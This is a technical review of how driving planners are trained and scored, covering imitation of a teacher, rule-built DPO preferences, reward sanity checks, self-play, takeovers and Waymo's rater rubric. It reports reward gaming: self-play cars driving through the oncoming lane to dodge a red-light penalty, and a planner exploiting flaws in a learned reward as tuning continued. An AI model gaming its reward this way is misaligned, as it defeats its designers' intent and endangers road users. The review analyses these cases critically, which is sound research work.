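The camera planner learns from the teacher, which takes over at each of about 100,000 recorded frames and drives for four seconds. Like DrivoR, the camera planner proposes 64 trajectories and picks the one with the highest predicted PDMS, the benchmark's own score. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the teacher's trajectory, so the others can represent different manoeuvres.

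A smaller version of the camera planner had a PDMS of 93.9 when trained on human trajectories and 93.6 when trained on the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the teacher also drove toward destinations that the human driver hadn't chosen. The teacher's trajectories along the recorded route were therefore no better as training data than the human's, and the gain came from adding trajectories to other destinations.

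### What it means to beat the log

The headline result belongs to the teacher. nuPlan is a closed-loop benchmark of 15-second scenarios, which scores progress, safety, compliance and comfort out of 100. When the teacher also compares up to 64 possible actions before each move, its mean score is 93.57 over three test sets, each run in two traffic modes. Replaying the human driver's recorded trajectory gives an average of 83.1. Most of that gap comes from one of the two modes:

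| Other traffic | Replayed human | Teacher with search |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles repeat their recorded motion | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Vehicles react, following a simple rule | 75.0 | 92.9 |

In the second mode, the surrounding vehicles no longer follow the recording, while the human's car repeats its recorded path. It can therefore hit a simulated car that brakes in front of it. A real driver would brake too, so the 18-point gap is weak evidence about human driving. The 3-point gap in the first mode is a fairer comparison.

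With 237,000 extra simulated training scenes, the camera planner reached a PDMS of 95.3 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for human drivers. Its advantage came from progress, where it scored 5 points higher than the humans. This added about 2.1 points to its PDMS, but it lost about 1.6 points elsewhere. It caused a collision in at least 0.8% of scenes, and the human drivers caused none. In the scenes that *DriveZero* illustrates, the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, and the planner drives on. The planner may be driving better, or the human may have had a reason to wait that is missing from the recorded data, and PDMS can't distinguish these cases.

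nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations, and neither does the teacher's reward. In a separate experiment on a smaller training setup, a teacher without a red-light penalty had a violation rate of 3.88%, counting only scenes where the human obeyed the light. Adding a penalty cut the rate to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. An engineer choosing between the two by nuPlan score would pick the one that runs more red lights.

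The best evidence for the method comes from HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructed real scenes, because nobody trained these planners on its score. The camera planner with extra scenes scored 46.6. Rowe and colleagues' planner scored 38.5, and a version of DrivoR that learned from human trajectories and a similar set of extra scenes scored 38.1. The planners also use different image networks, so the teacher may not explain the whole difference. Still, human logs clearly don't set the upper limit on a planner's score in simulation. *DriveZero* didn't measure whether passengers would prefer to ride in the higher-scoring car.

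### Preferences computed from rules

DPO trains a planner on pairs of better and worse trajectories, which sounds like learning from people's choices. In Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, a formula makes the choices. Their planner assigns a probability to each of 8,192 template trajectories, which they obtained by clustering human driving. In the first stage, they train it toward a target distribution:

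$$p(a) \propto \text{PDMS}(a)\times \text{Sim}(a)^{0.1}$$

$\text{Sim}(a)$ falls exponentially as template $a$ gets further from the logged trajectory. In the cyclist example, following has a PDMS of 0.75 and a clean pass has a PDMS of 1. If the two templates are 5 metres apart at each of the eight waypoints, the target makes following about three times as probable as passing when the recorded driver followed, and passing about five and a half times as probable as following when the driver passed. So the choice between two safe manoeuvres still depends largely on the log, while the PDMS factor removes trajectories that crash or leave the road.

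In the second stage, the planner samples 1,024 trajectories per scene. The preferred trajectory is the one with the highest value under the formula above. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. For example, it might be an overtake that follows the human's line but drifts a little too far and hits something. These pairs teach the planner about small differences that matter for safety. DPO raised PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0, compared with 89.3 when the rejected trajectory was the one with the lowest value.

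No person compared any of these trajectories, and the only human contribution is the logged path. The same metric, PDMS, is used to build the pairs and to grade the result. The gain therefore shows that DPO can raise a score that engineers choose, but it isn't evidence that people prefer the driving. Shang and colleagues point out that the rules and the simulator limit what such preferences can express. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with different scoring, their planner completed 30.6% of routes without a violation, barely more than the best baseline's 30.0%. Its comfort score was 26.8, compared with 46.0 for the smoothest baseline.

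Shang and colleagues also tried the first stage without the similarity term. Progress rose from 84.0 to 85.9, but the time-to-collision score fell from 93.6 to 88.7. They describe the result as aggressive and unreasonable, so a hand-written reward can change driving style as a side effect.

### Rewards that rank trajectories wrongly

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks that engineers can apply to a reward before training anything. They tried them on 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten of these in detail, often by writing to the researchers. Five of the checks produced clear findings:

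| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage ways of driving, instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 did, for example by rewarding overtaking or penalising lane changes |
| Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a crash halfway a higher score than staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
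| Can a planner gain reward by behaving badly? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line existed |
| Did the researchers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |

The remaining checks look for outcomes that the reward omits, outcomes it counts twice, and incomplete descriptions in the published paper.

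The second check is easy to work through for the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

$$r = \text{distance} + 0.05\,\text{speed} - 0.00002\,\text{damage} - 2\,(\text{pavement} + \text{other lane})$$

The terms are changes in distance travelled toward the goal (metres), speed (km/h), collision damage (from 0 to 1), and the share of the car that is on the pavement or in the other lane. Knox and colleagues assume a one-kilometre route and a speed of 60 km/h:

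| Trajectory | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1000 + 3 | 1003 |
| Crashes halfway, in the other lane | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |

The crash ranks second under this reward, although almost anyone would rank it last. Destroying the car subtracts 0.00002 points, less than the car gains by moving a tenth of a millimetre.

A larger penalty $C$ for crashing would fix the order as soon as it exceeded 501, but the reward would still accept far too much risk. Suppose that a car completes a trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when

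$$0 = 1003\,p + (501 - C)(1-p)$$

For driving to earn more reward than staying parked only when the car crashes less than once per 1,000 kilometres, $C$ has to be about one million. Under the most cautious reward that Knox and colleagues examined, driving and staying parked earn the same reward at roughly one crash per kilometre, which is about 2,000 times their estimate of the crash rate for drunk teenage drivers.

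With such a large penalty, a planner that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a planner that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually as the planner improves.

The same calculation works for *DriveZero*'s teacher. If all six quality scores stay at 1, there is only one goal, and later rewards aren't discounted, then a parked car earns 1, a successful drive earns 1.5, and a crash halfway earns −0.5. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but driving earns as much on average as staying parked even if one drive in four ends in a crash. The actual teacher crashes far less often, because a drive without a crash always earns more than one with a crash. This tolerance for crashes matters when the choice is between taking a risk and waiting, as it is for a driver behind the cyclist.

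Knox and colleagues treat trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign, because a reward tuned to one algorithm and one set of tests may fail with others. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats repeated revision as unavoidable. Engineers choose a reward, find a situation where it encourages the wrong behaviour, and revise it, sometimes after the car is on the road. The paper's method speeds this up by searching for situations where the current reward is likely to fail and showing them to the engineer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly.

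### Loopholes at traffic lights and stop signs

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained planners for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which one planner drives all the moving cars in a scene and learns from how they interact. It aimed to reproduce the Gigaflow system and, like Gigaflow, gives different cars different reward weights. The reward covers waypoints, collisions, road edges, red lights, comfort and lane position. The planner does not learn from human driving.

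In their simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it crosses the line. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to use that lane to drive around it and run the light without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations from tests in CARLA and found this behaviour in 16% of them. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also counts a violation when a car has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction as the light turns red, which the training reward didn't penalise.

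A planner won't necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward. Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although its reward was very similar to that of Sisask and colleagues, as far as they can tell. They can't explain the difference. Their planner is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored 29 on CARLA's main test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

The reward had no term for stop signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, and the team didn't want cars to stop for no reason. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24% it yielded, but stopped before or after the sign. In the other 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

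To find out whether the planner used the signs, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car coming from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When they hid the stop lines from the planner and ran the encounters again, only one outcome changed. The cars had learned to avoid each other, because collisions reduced their reward, but there was no evidence that they had learned which car has priority.

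Behaviour at pedestrian crossings was similar. When a pedestrian was walking across, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. Passing behind avoids a collision and earns full reward, but many pedestrians would object to it.

A simple penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red would close the red-light loophole. Sisask and colleagues can't write a reward for yielding at a stop line because they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. They suggest adding human driving data instead.

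Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) tried such a combination in *SPACER*. They gave self-play cars extra reward for actions to which a model trained on human driving assigns high probability, and added an anchor term based on that model. The minimum average displacement error (ADE) from recorded human trajectories fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres, compared with 1.5 metres for the human-trained model. Such a planner would learn to do what the drivers in the data usually did at a stop line, including drivers who did not fully stop.

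## What counts as a human preference about driving

Sisask and colleagues had no formula for whether a car has yielded at a stop line, but most drivers can tell by watching. Preference alignment turns that kind of judgement into training data. A preference signal is any judgement, by a person or a stand-in, that one trajectory is better than another. Researchers use at least seven kinds:

| Signal | What researchers collect | What it measures |
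|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A person picks the better of two drives | Which drive that person thinks better answers the question |
| Rubric score | A trained rater scores a trajectory against written criteria | How well the trajectory meets the criteria |
| Takeover | A driver takes control from the automated system | That the driver wanted something else strongly enough to act |
| Style-labelled demonstration | Human driving with a label such as "aggressive" | What driving with that label looks like |
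| The user's own driving | Recordings of the future passenger at the wheel | That person's driving habits |
| Model judgement | A vision-language model picks or scores trajectories | How well a trajectory fits the prompt and the norms the model learned |
| Inferred pair | Software ranks a planner's samples by their similarity to a log | Similarity to what one driver did |

These signals can conflict for the same drive. If the car passes the cyclist cleanly, a trained rater might give it the top score, the driver might take over out of fear, and people comparing videos might prefer one where the car stays behind the cyclist.

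### Choosing between two drives

The standard way to turn pairwise choices into a reward assumes that the probability of choosing drive $A$ over drive $B$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of people choose to pass a cyclist rather than follow behind, the reward for passing must be 0.85 higher. The model gives the same number whether each person chooses passing 70% of the time, or 70% of people always choose it and 30% never do. Pooling people's answers therefore blends driving styles, just as pooling their driving logs does.

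The wording of the question also affects which preference is measured. Li and colleagues asked five professional annotators which plan better matched a requested style, in this case aggressive driving, without telling them which planner had made each plan. An annotator could choose the more aggressive plan and still prefer to ride in a car following the other one.

A rater's choice can also depend on how well they think the car drives. If a video ends with the car in the oncoming lane, halfway past the cyclist, a rater who thinks it drives well sees an efficient pass, while one who expects mistakes sees the start of a crash. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with driving simulator videos in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash,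 and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair.

People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only the 146 of 259 participants who passed the quality checks, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Still, a choice to stay behind the cyclist may reflect distrust of this particular car, and it could become the wrong choice once training has improved the car.

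Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative clips of the planner's current driving. Their simulations support this only in part. They trained an agent to cross a small grid with cliffs, using choices from simulated raters. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced a better agent (an average return of −7.4) than raters who assumed perfect control (−8.5). When it moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced the better agent (3.1, against 1.5 for raters who knew the rate). Underestimating the agent's control also lowered the return, from 7.9 to 3.5 when raters expected 10% random moves from an agent that made none.

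Passengers can also compare drives while sitting in the car. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the car drives twice with different settings and the passenger picks the better drive. The software then updates its estimate of the passenger's taste, allowing for contradictory answers, and chooses the settings for the next two drives. In their scenario, tuning more than three settings took an impractical number of drives, and some of those drives would be unpleasant.

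Theiner and colleagues therefore start the process with 243 artificial comparisons derived from recordings of human drivers on a test track. This made learning faster, but their test passenger was also simulated, with preferences modelled on another driver from the same track. The shortcut should work best if passengers like to be driven the way human drivers drive. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise uses three invented passengers, one of whom cares only about speed. Tests like these can show whether an algorithm recovers a preference that its designers made up, but not what real passengers want.

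### Waymo's scoring rubric

Waymo designed its rating scheme for rare situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, present 4,021 recordings of events that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a cyclist losing control or debris on the road. The rating process has three steps:

1. A labeller finds the critical moment, the earliest frame that clearly shows the event and the car's first response to it.
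2. An existing model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software sorts them by manoeuvre and keeps a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. A trained rater chooses three of these, including at least one good one, and scores each out of 10.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories must score at least 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for safety and feasibility.

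Taken literally, the rubric penalizes crashes lightly. A trajectory with a single safety fault keeps 8 points, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. A trajectory with all five faults still has 2 points before any extra deductions. In practice, many trajectories score below 6, especially the worst of the three, so raters must often find several faults or use their discretion.

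Raters also judge with hindsight, because their software shows how each trajectory would have fitted in with what other road users did next. If an oncoming car happened to turn off the road, a reckless pass can look safe and a sensible decision to wait inefficient.

To score a new plan, Waymo compares it with the three rated trajectories. The resulting Rater Feedback Score (RFS) uses the car's planned position after 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated position has a rectangular trust region around it, and a plan inside that region receives the trajectory's full score, $s$. Outside the region, the score falls exponentially:

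$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right\}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ is how far the plan is ahead of or behind the rated position, and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ is how far it is to the side. The tolerances $\tau$ depend on the rated trajectory's initial speed. At 11 metres per second or more, they are 4 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. At lower speeds they shrink steadily, reaching half those values at 1.4 metres per second. RFS takes the highest of the three scores at each time and averages the two results. If the average is below 4, the plan receives 4.

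Suppose the car is behind the cyclist at 6.2 metres per second (22 km/h), which reduces the tolerances to 75% of their full size. A rater has given 10 to a clean pass, 9 to following, and 8 to braking hard and dropping back. The planner chooses to pass, but a little faster than in the rated pass:

| Time | Distance from the rated pass | Tolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.4 m ahead, 0.6 m to the side | 3 m and 0.75 m | 10 |
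| 5 seconds | 7 m ahead, 0.6 m to the side | 5.4 m and 1.35 m | 10 × 0.1^0.30 = 5.1 |

The other two trajectories are too far away to give a higher score, so the plan's RFS is 7.5. A plan that closely matches the rated following trajectory gets 9.

The tolerances can hide dangerous differences between plans. If the rated pass leaves 1 metre between the car and the cyclist, a plan that goes 0.7 metres closer still gets the full 10 points. Because scores have a floor of 4, a plan that crashes can also get the same score as a sensible manoeuvre that none of the three trajectories covers.

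To check the measure, Xu, Lin and colleagues trained a planner on the new dataset, then gave it more cameras, then let it draw several samples. Its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This is reassuring if each change improved the driving, but the experiment doesn't test that separately.

RFS measures agreement with a norm, not personal taste. The rubric defines good driving, so two raters who apply it well should give similar scores. A passenger who likes to hang back behind cyclists can't express that preference, because the rubric counts overly cautious braking as a fault. The ratings are therefore better suited to testing whether a planner can handle a hazard such as a falling scooter than to choosing between two competent driving styles.

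### Takeovers and style labels at Li Auto

Drivers of partly automated cars already intervene when they dislike what the car is doing, so carmakers can collect takeovers without asking anyone to rate anything. Li and colleagues, several of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, first tried labelling recordings by hand, but this was inefficient. Much ordinary driving has no clear style. They therefore used takeovers to find "preference scenarios", situations where different styles lead to visibly different behaviour:

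1. They sort takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and keep only those that relate to driving style.
2. They use the classes to write rules or train models that find similar situations in large amounts of driving data. Overtaking in the oncoming lane is one example.
3. Software marks the key frames, where the car makes a significant change of speed or direction. If the label comes too early, the defining action hasn't happened yet. If it comes too late, the action is already under way.
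4. Inspectors check a random sample and can revise the definitions or add new situations.

This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, with 78,041 frames in total. Li and colleagues used 3,835 clips for training, 337 for validation and 317 for testing.

In this process, takeovers are mainly used to find clips. The planner learns from the human trajectory in each clip, so the finished dataset consists of demonstrations labelled by style. These show what annotators call aggressive driving, but not whether anyone wants to ride in a car that drives that way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that annotations can be subjective and inconsistent. Because every clip is of aggressive driving, the dataset also doesn't show what a cautious driver would have done in the same scene.

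A takeover used directly as a preference provides only half of a comparison. The driver rejected what the car was doing or seemed about to do, but the car never finished the maneuver, so the rejected trajectory is missing. The absence of a takeover also does not mean the driver approved. A driver who is mildly bored behind a cyclist may put up with it rather than take over.

### A takeover made from fear

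Suppose the car pulls out to pass the cyclist while another car approaches in the distance. The car would finish passing four seconds before the two cars met, but the driver panics, brakes and moves back behind the cyclist.

Li Auto's method would probably class this takeover as "too aggressive". The key frame would be the moment of braking, and the recorded human trajectory would show the driver following instead of passing. Training a cautious style on this clip would teach the planner to follow where passing was safe. An inspector might remove the clip, but none of the steps Li and colleagues describe checks whether the car's own plan was safe.

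The takeover is still good evidence that the ride frightened the driver, which a carmaker has reason to avoid, but it is poor evidence that the pass was dangerous or that the driver would still object after a month with the car. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study, found that trust plays an important role in which style people prefer and whether they take over. A label that reflects low trust could become outdated as the driver gets used to the car.

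An engineer could simulate the interrupted plan to check whether the driver needed to take over. This isn't foolproof, because the other road users' recorded movements include their reactions to the takeover. Asking the driver would also help. A camera pointed at the driver's face probably wouldn't, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), which tested 32 people with a calm and a dynamic driving style.

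All 32 correctly identified the style when a pedestrian crossed the road, but seven got it wrong when there was no pedestrian. This supports Li Auto's decision to look for style in critical situations, though those are also the situations most likely to frighten a driver.

The opposite mistake, failing to take over when necessary, is harder to find because the log contains no takeover. For example, a driver who trusts the car too much may allow a dangerous pass.

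### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Recording the user's own driving requires no raters or labels, but treating that driving as a preference assumes that people want the same things when they are passengers as when they drive.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with 15 students. Each student drove a 15-kilometre route in a simulator, then returned at a later date to ride through parts of it as a passenger. They experienced four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving by its quirks. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

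Basu and colleagues also calculated how defensive each style was, from measurements such as following distance, the gap during lane changes and speed in turns. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet in each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. Between 46% and 67% failed to identify their actual style. In defensiveness, the style people thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. During a replay of their own driving, one participant remarked that the car had left more room than they would have.

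Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The high correlation could also arise if people first decide which style they like and then assume it is theirs. The preference for defensive driving depended on the situation. It was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one of the others the average choice was bolder than the participants' own driving. Nine of the 15 people preferred a different style from their own in at least one task. The statistical test treats about 60 answers from these 15 people as independent, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

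A larger survey also found a preference for calmer driving. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) describes research at Florida Atlantic University, where 352 people answered 46 questions about their own driving and how a self-driving car should behave. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own reported driving style. Among people who trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, however, the two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

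The survey's results partly conflict with those of Basu and colleagues. Most respondents wanted a calmer driving style than the one they believed they had, while Basu and colleagues' students generally chose the style they believed was their own. One possible reason is that the students had just experienced the rides, while the respondents had to imagine them.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive on a motorway in a moving simulator with a real car body, then adjust an automated car until its driving felt comfortable. The automated rides were slower and smoother than the manual driving, with longer following gaps and a more central lane position. But participants couldn't adjust lane position, so that difference came from the automation itself, and some of the extra smoothness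 may have too.

Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences for automated driving were often the inverse of how they drove manually. If everyone chose a calmer driving style than their own, that alone could make the similarity measure negative, depending on how the researchers standardised the data. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the boldest drivers chose the most cautious cars.

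Not everyone prefers a calmer car, and older drivers have sometimes preferred automated driving that was faster than their own. The three studies also relied on simulators or questionnaires, where misjudging a gap has no consequences. Even so, they are good reason not to use a passenger's own driving as the planner's target. It may work better as a starting point that the planner adjusts based on the passenger's later choices.

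### Preferences without human judges

People take longer to compare traffic simulations when the scene contains more road users. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) studied simulated traffic with up to 128 road users and timed five people who compared 500 pairs of simulations for realism. A comparison took 0.7 seconds on average with one road user in the scene and 42.1 seconds with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would have needed about 633 days to label the data for their experiments. The 0.7-second average suggests that labelling time is a weaker objection for a planner that controls one car, although it leaves little time for careful judgement.

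A vision-language model can replace the human judge, as Gemini does in VL-DPO. The model applies general norms and the criteria in its prompt, so its judgements resemble a rubric score more than a passenger's taste. It can also misjudge a gap or a speed that isn't clear from its input. Tian and Goel argue that such feedback is hard to transfer to driving because different models often need different kinds of input.

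They infer preferences from existing logs instead. For each scene, their model generates 64 possible continuations, and software ranks them by distance from what really happened. The 16 closest count as preferred and the 16 farthest as rejected, which gives 16 pairs.

The distance depends on five features of each road user at each moment: collisions, distance from the road edge, clearance from others, control effort and speed. Tian and Goel weight these 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1. A technique called optimal transport then matches moments in the sample with moments in the log so that the total difference is as small as possible:

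$$d = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi_t^{\text{sample}},\,\phi_{t'}^{\text{log}}\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Here $\phi$ is the set of features at one moment, $c$ is the weighted difference between two sets, and $\mu^*$ is the best matching. The full measure adds up these distances over all road users. If the simulated car passes the cyclist a second later than the real car did, the two drives can still match well, whereas ADE would penalise the delay. But the matching ignores order, so a car that speeds up and then slows down can match one that slows down and then speeds up.

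Tian and Goel tested the method on a small MotionLM model, using a Waymo benchmark that scores the realism of simulated traffic:

| Training after imitation | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.721 |
| Pairs ranked by ADE | 0.714 |
| Imitation of the 32 closest samples | 0.723 |
| Pairs ranked by all five features | 0.739 |

The choice of features made a large difference. Using collisions alone raised the score to 0.724, but using progress alone lowered it to 0.710 and comfort alone to 0.705. Nobody labels the pairs, but engineers still decide what counts as similar, much as they do when they write a reward by hand. The benchmark uses the same features to describe road users, which probably favours this method over ranking by ADE. The number of pairs also mattered, and tuning made the model worse when there was an average of only half a pair per scene.

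A simpler way to create pairs is to treat the human drive as better than every generated one, but a model trained this way can misjudge which driving people prefer. Tian and Goel trained a classifier to distinguish human from generated traffic, and it relied heavily on smoothness. It gave a smooth simulation with vehicles stuck on the road an 88% chance of being the kind people prefer, compared with 19% for a more humanlike simulation with zigzag paths. Ranking generated samples against one another avoids this particular shortcut.

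The inferred pairs still measure what drivers did, which may differ from what passengers want. In the cyclist example, a planner that matches the logs would produce about 45 following and 19 passing trajectories in 64 samples. If the recorded driver followed, the 16 closest samples would probably all follow and the 16 farthest would all pass, so every pair would favour following; if the driver passed, every pair would favour passing. Over many scenes, about 70% of the pairs would favour following, because 70% of the drivers followed.

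That is a suitable target for simulated traffic, which should behave like real drivers. For a passenger's car, it largely repeats what the planner has already learned from imitation, including the drivers' mistakes. If the log comes from the driver who panicked and braked behind the cyclist, the software is likely to produce 16 pairs that label a safe pass as the worse choice.

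## How a preference changes a generative planner

If a judge, human or not, prefers that the car pass the cyclist rather than follow, training has to change the planner's weights to make passing more probable in such scenes. Some methods first learn a reward from many comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. Others score the planner's own samples with a formula, or train on pairs of trajectories without a separate reward. Most also need an anchor term, because training a planner to raise a score can erase much of what it learned by imitation.

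### Learning a reward from comparisons

The diffusion planner in Gen-Drive, by Huang and colleagues, generates a five-second future for 50 road users, including the car itself. A reward model scores each generated future.

The reward model's training data came from 5,000 scenes, with 32 varied plans generated and 50 pairs compared in each. Simple checks for collisions and leaving the road settled the obvious cases. For the rest, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, used a camera picture, top-down drawings of both futures and the planned coordinates to pick the better plan. In the paper's example, GPT-4o prefers the more curved plan because it seems more responsive to dense traffic, but in the printed part of its explanation, GPT-4o doesn't name any road user that the plan avoids.

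If $A$ is the preferred future and $B$ the rejected one, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This training objective is based on the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls as the preferred future's reward increases relative to the other's. Once trained, the network can score futures that no judge has compared.

The next step is to make high-scoring plans more probable. For a diffusion planner, training does this one denoising step at a time. Each step is a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts:

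$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, o) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t, o),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Huang and colleagues therefore treat denoising as a sequence of ten decisions, with a reward after the last one. Suppose that at one step the predicted mean is 1.0 metres left of the lane's centre and the random draw is 1.2 metres left. The update moves the mean toward 1.2 metres if the finished plan earns a high reward, and away from it if the reward is low. A single draw may have had nothing to do with the result, but such accidents cancel out over many samples. Such methods are called policy gradients.

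Two safeguards limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a step's probability more than 1% from its value when the planner drew the sample. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a second term penalises distance from the recorded trajectories, so the planner is still trained to imitate them. Their text instead describes this term as keeping plans close to the original ones.

They tested the planner in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation, where other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. Here are the scores out of 100:

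| Planner | One plan | Best of 16 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, PDM score selects | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| Before tuning, learned reward selects | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Tuned on the PDM score | 85.5 | not reported |
| Tuned on the learned reward | 86.3 | 87.5 |

Tuning on the PDM score, NAVSIM's hand-written score, raised the single-plan result by 2.9 points, and tuning on the learned reward raised it by 3.7. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning with any sensible reward, and learning the reward from comparisons added only 0.8 points. The learned reward was more clearly better when used to select plans, where the hand-written score made the results worse. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 91.2, still higher than every version of the generative planner.

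The gains also depended on the number of tuning steps. With the best of 16 plans, the planner scored 84.4 after 500 steps, 87.5 after 1,000, 84.6 after 1,500 and 81.2 after 2,000. Only the 1,000-step version beat the untuned planner's 85.1. Huang and colleagues attribute the late decline to the planner exploiting flaws in the reward model. This is plausible but doesn't explain the low score at 500 steps. Without repeated runs, some of the peak at 1,000 steps could be due to chance.

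### Comparing samples from the same scene

A reward of 0.8 means little by itself, because some scenes are easier than others. PPO uses its critic to correct for this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

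Li and colleagues adapted GRPO to their diffusion planner and named the result TrajHF. They wanted to avoid a critic partly because it would need time to catch up with a planner that already drives well. For each scene in their set of aggressive clips, the algorithm does the following:

1. The current planner generates $K = 8$ trajectories from different random noise.
2. A formula gives each trajectory a reward $r_k$.
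3. The software converts the rewards into group-relative advantages:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

4. An update makes the denoising steps of trajectories with positive advantages more probable, and those of the others less probable.
5. The same update includes an anchor term that keeps the planner close to a frozen copy of its pretrained self.

Take a group of four instead of eight. The recorded driver passed the cyclist, two candidates pass in much the same way, and two pull out late:

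| Candidate | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| Slightly slower pass | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Late pass | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.73 |
| Very late pass | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

The four rewards have a mean of −0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.41. All are negative, but the first two candidates become more probable because their rewards are above the average for this scene.

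The loss for step 4 adds up the log-probabilities of all the denoising steps, weighted by the advantages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \sum_{t=1}^{10} \gamma^{\,t-1} \log p_\theta\big(x^k_{t-1} \mid x^k_t, o\big)$$

(Li and colleagues print this without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising their version would make the best samples less probable.) The factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to the noisiest steps, which come first. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, the first step would count 39% as much as the last. This weighting may not suit changing manoeuvres, because the choice between following and passing is still open in the early steps and mostly settled by the later ones.

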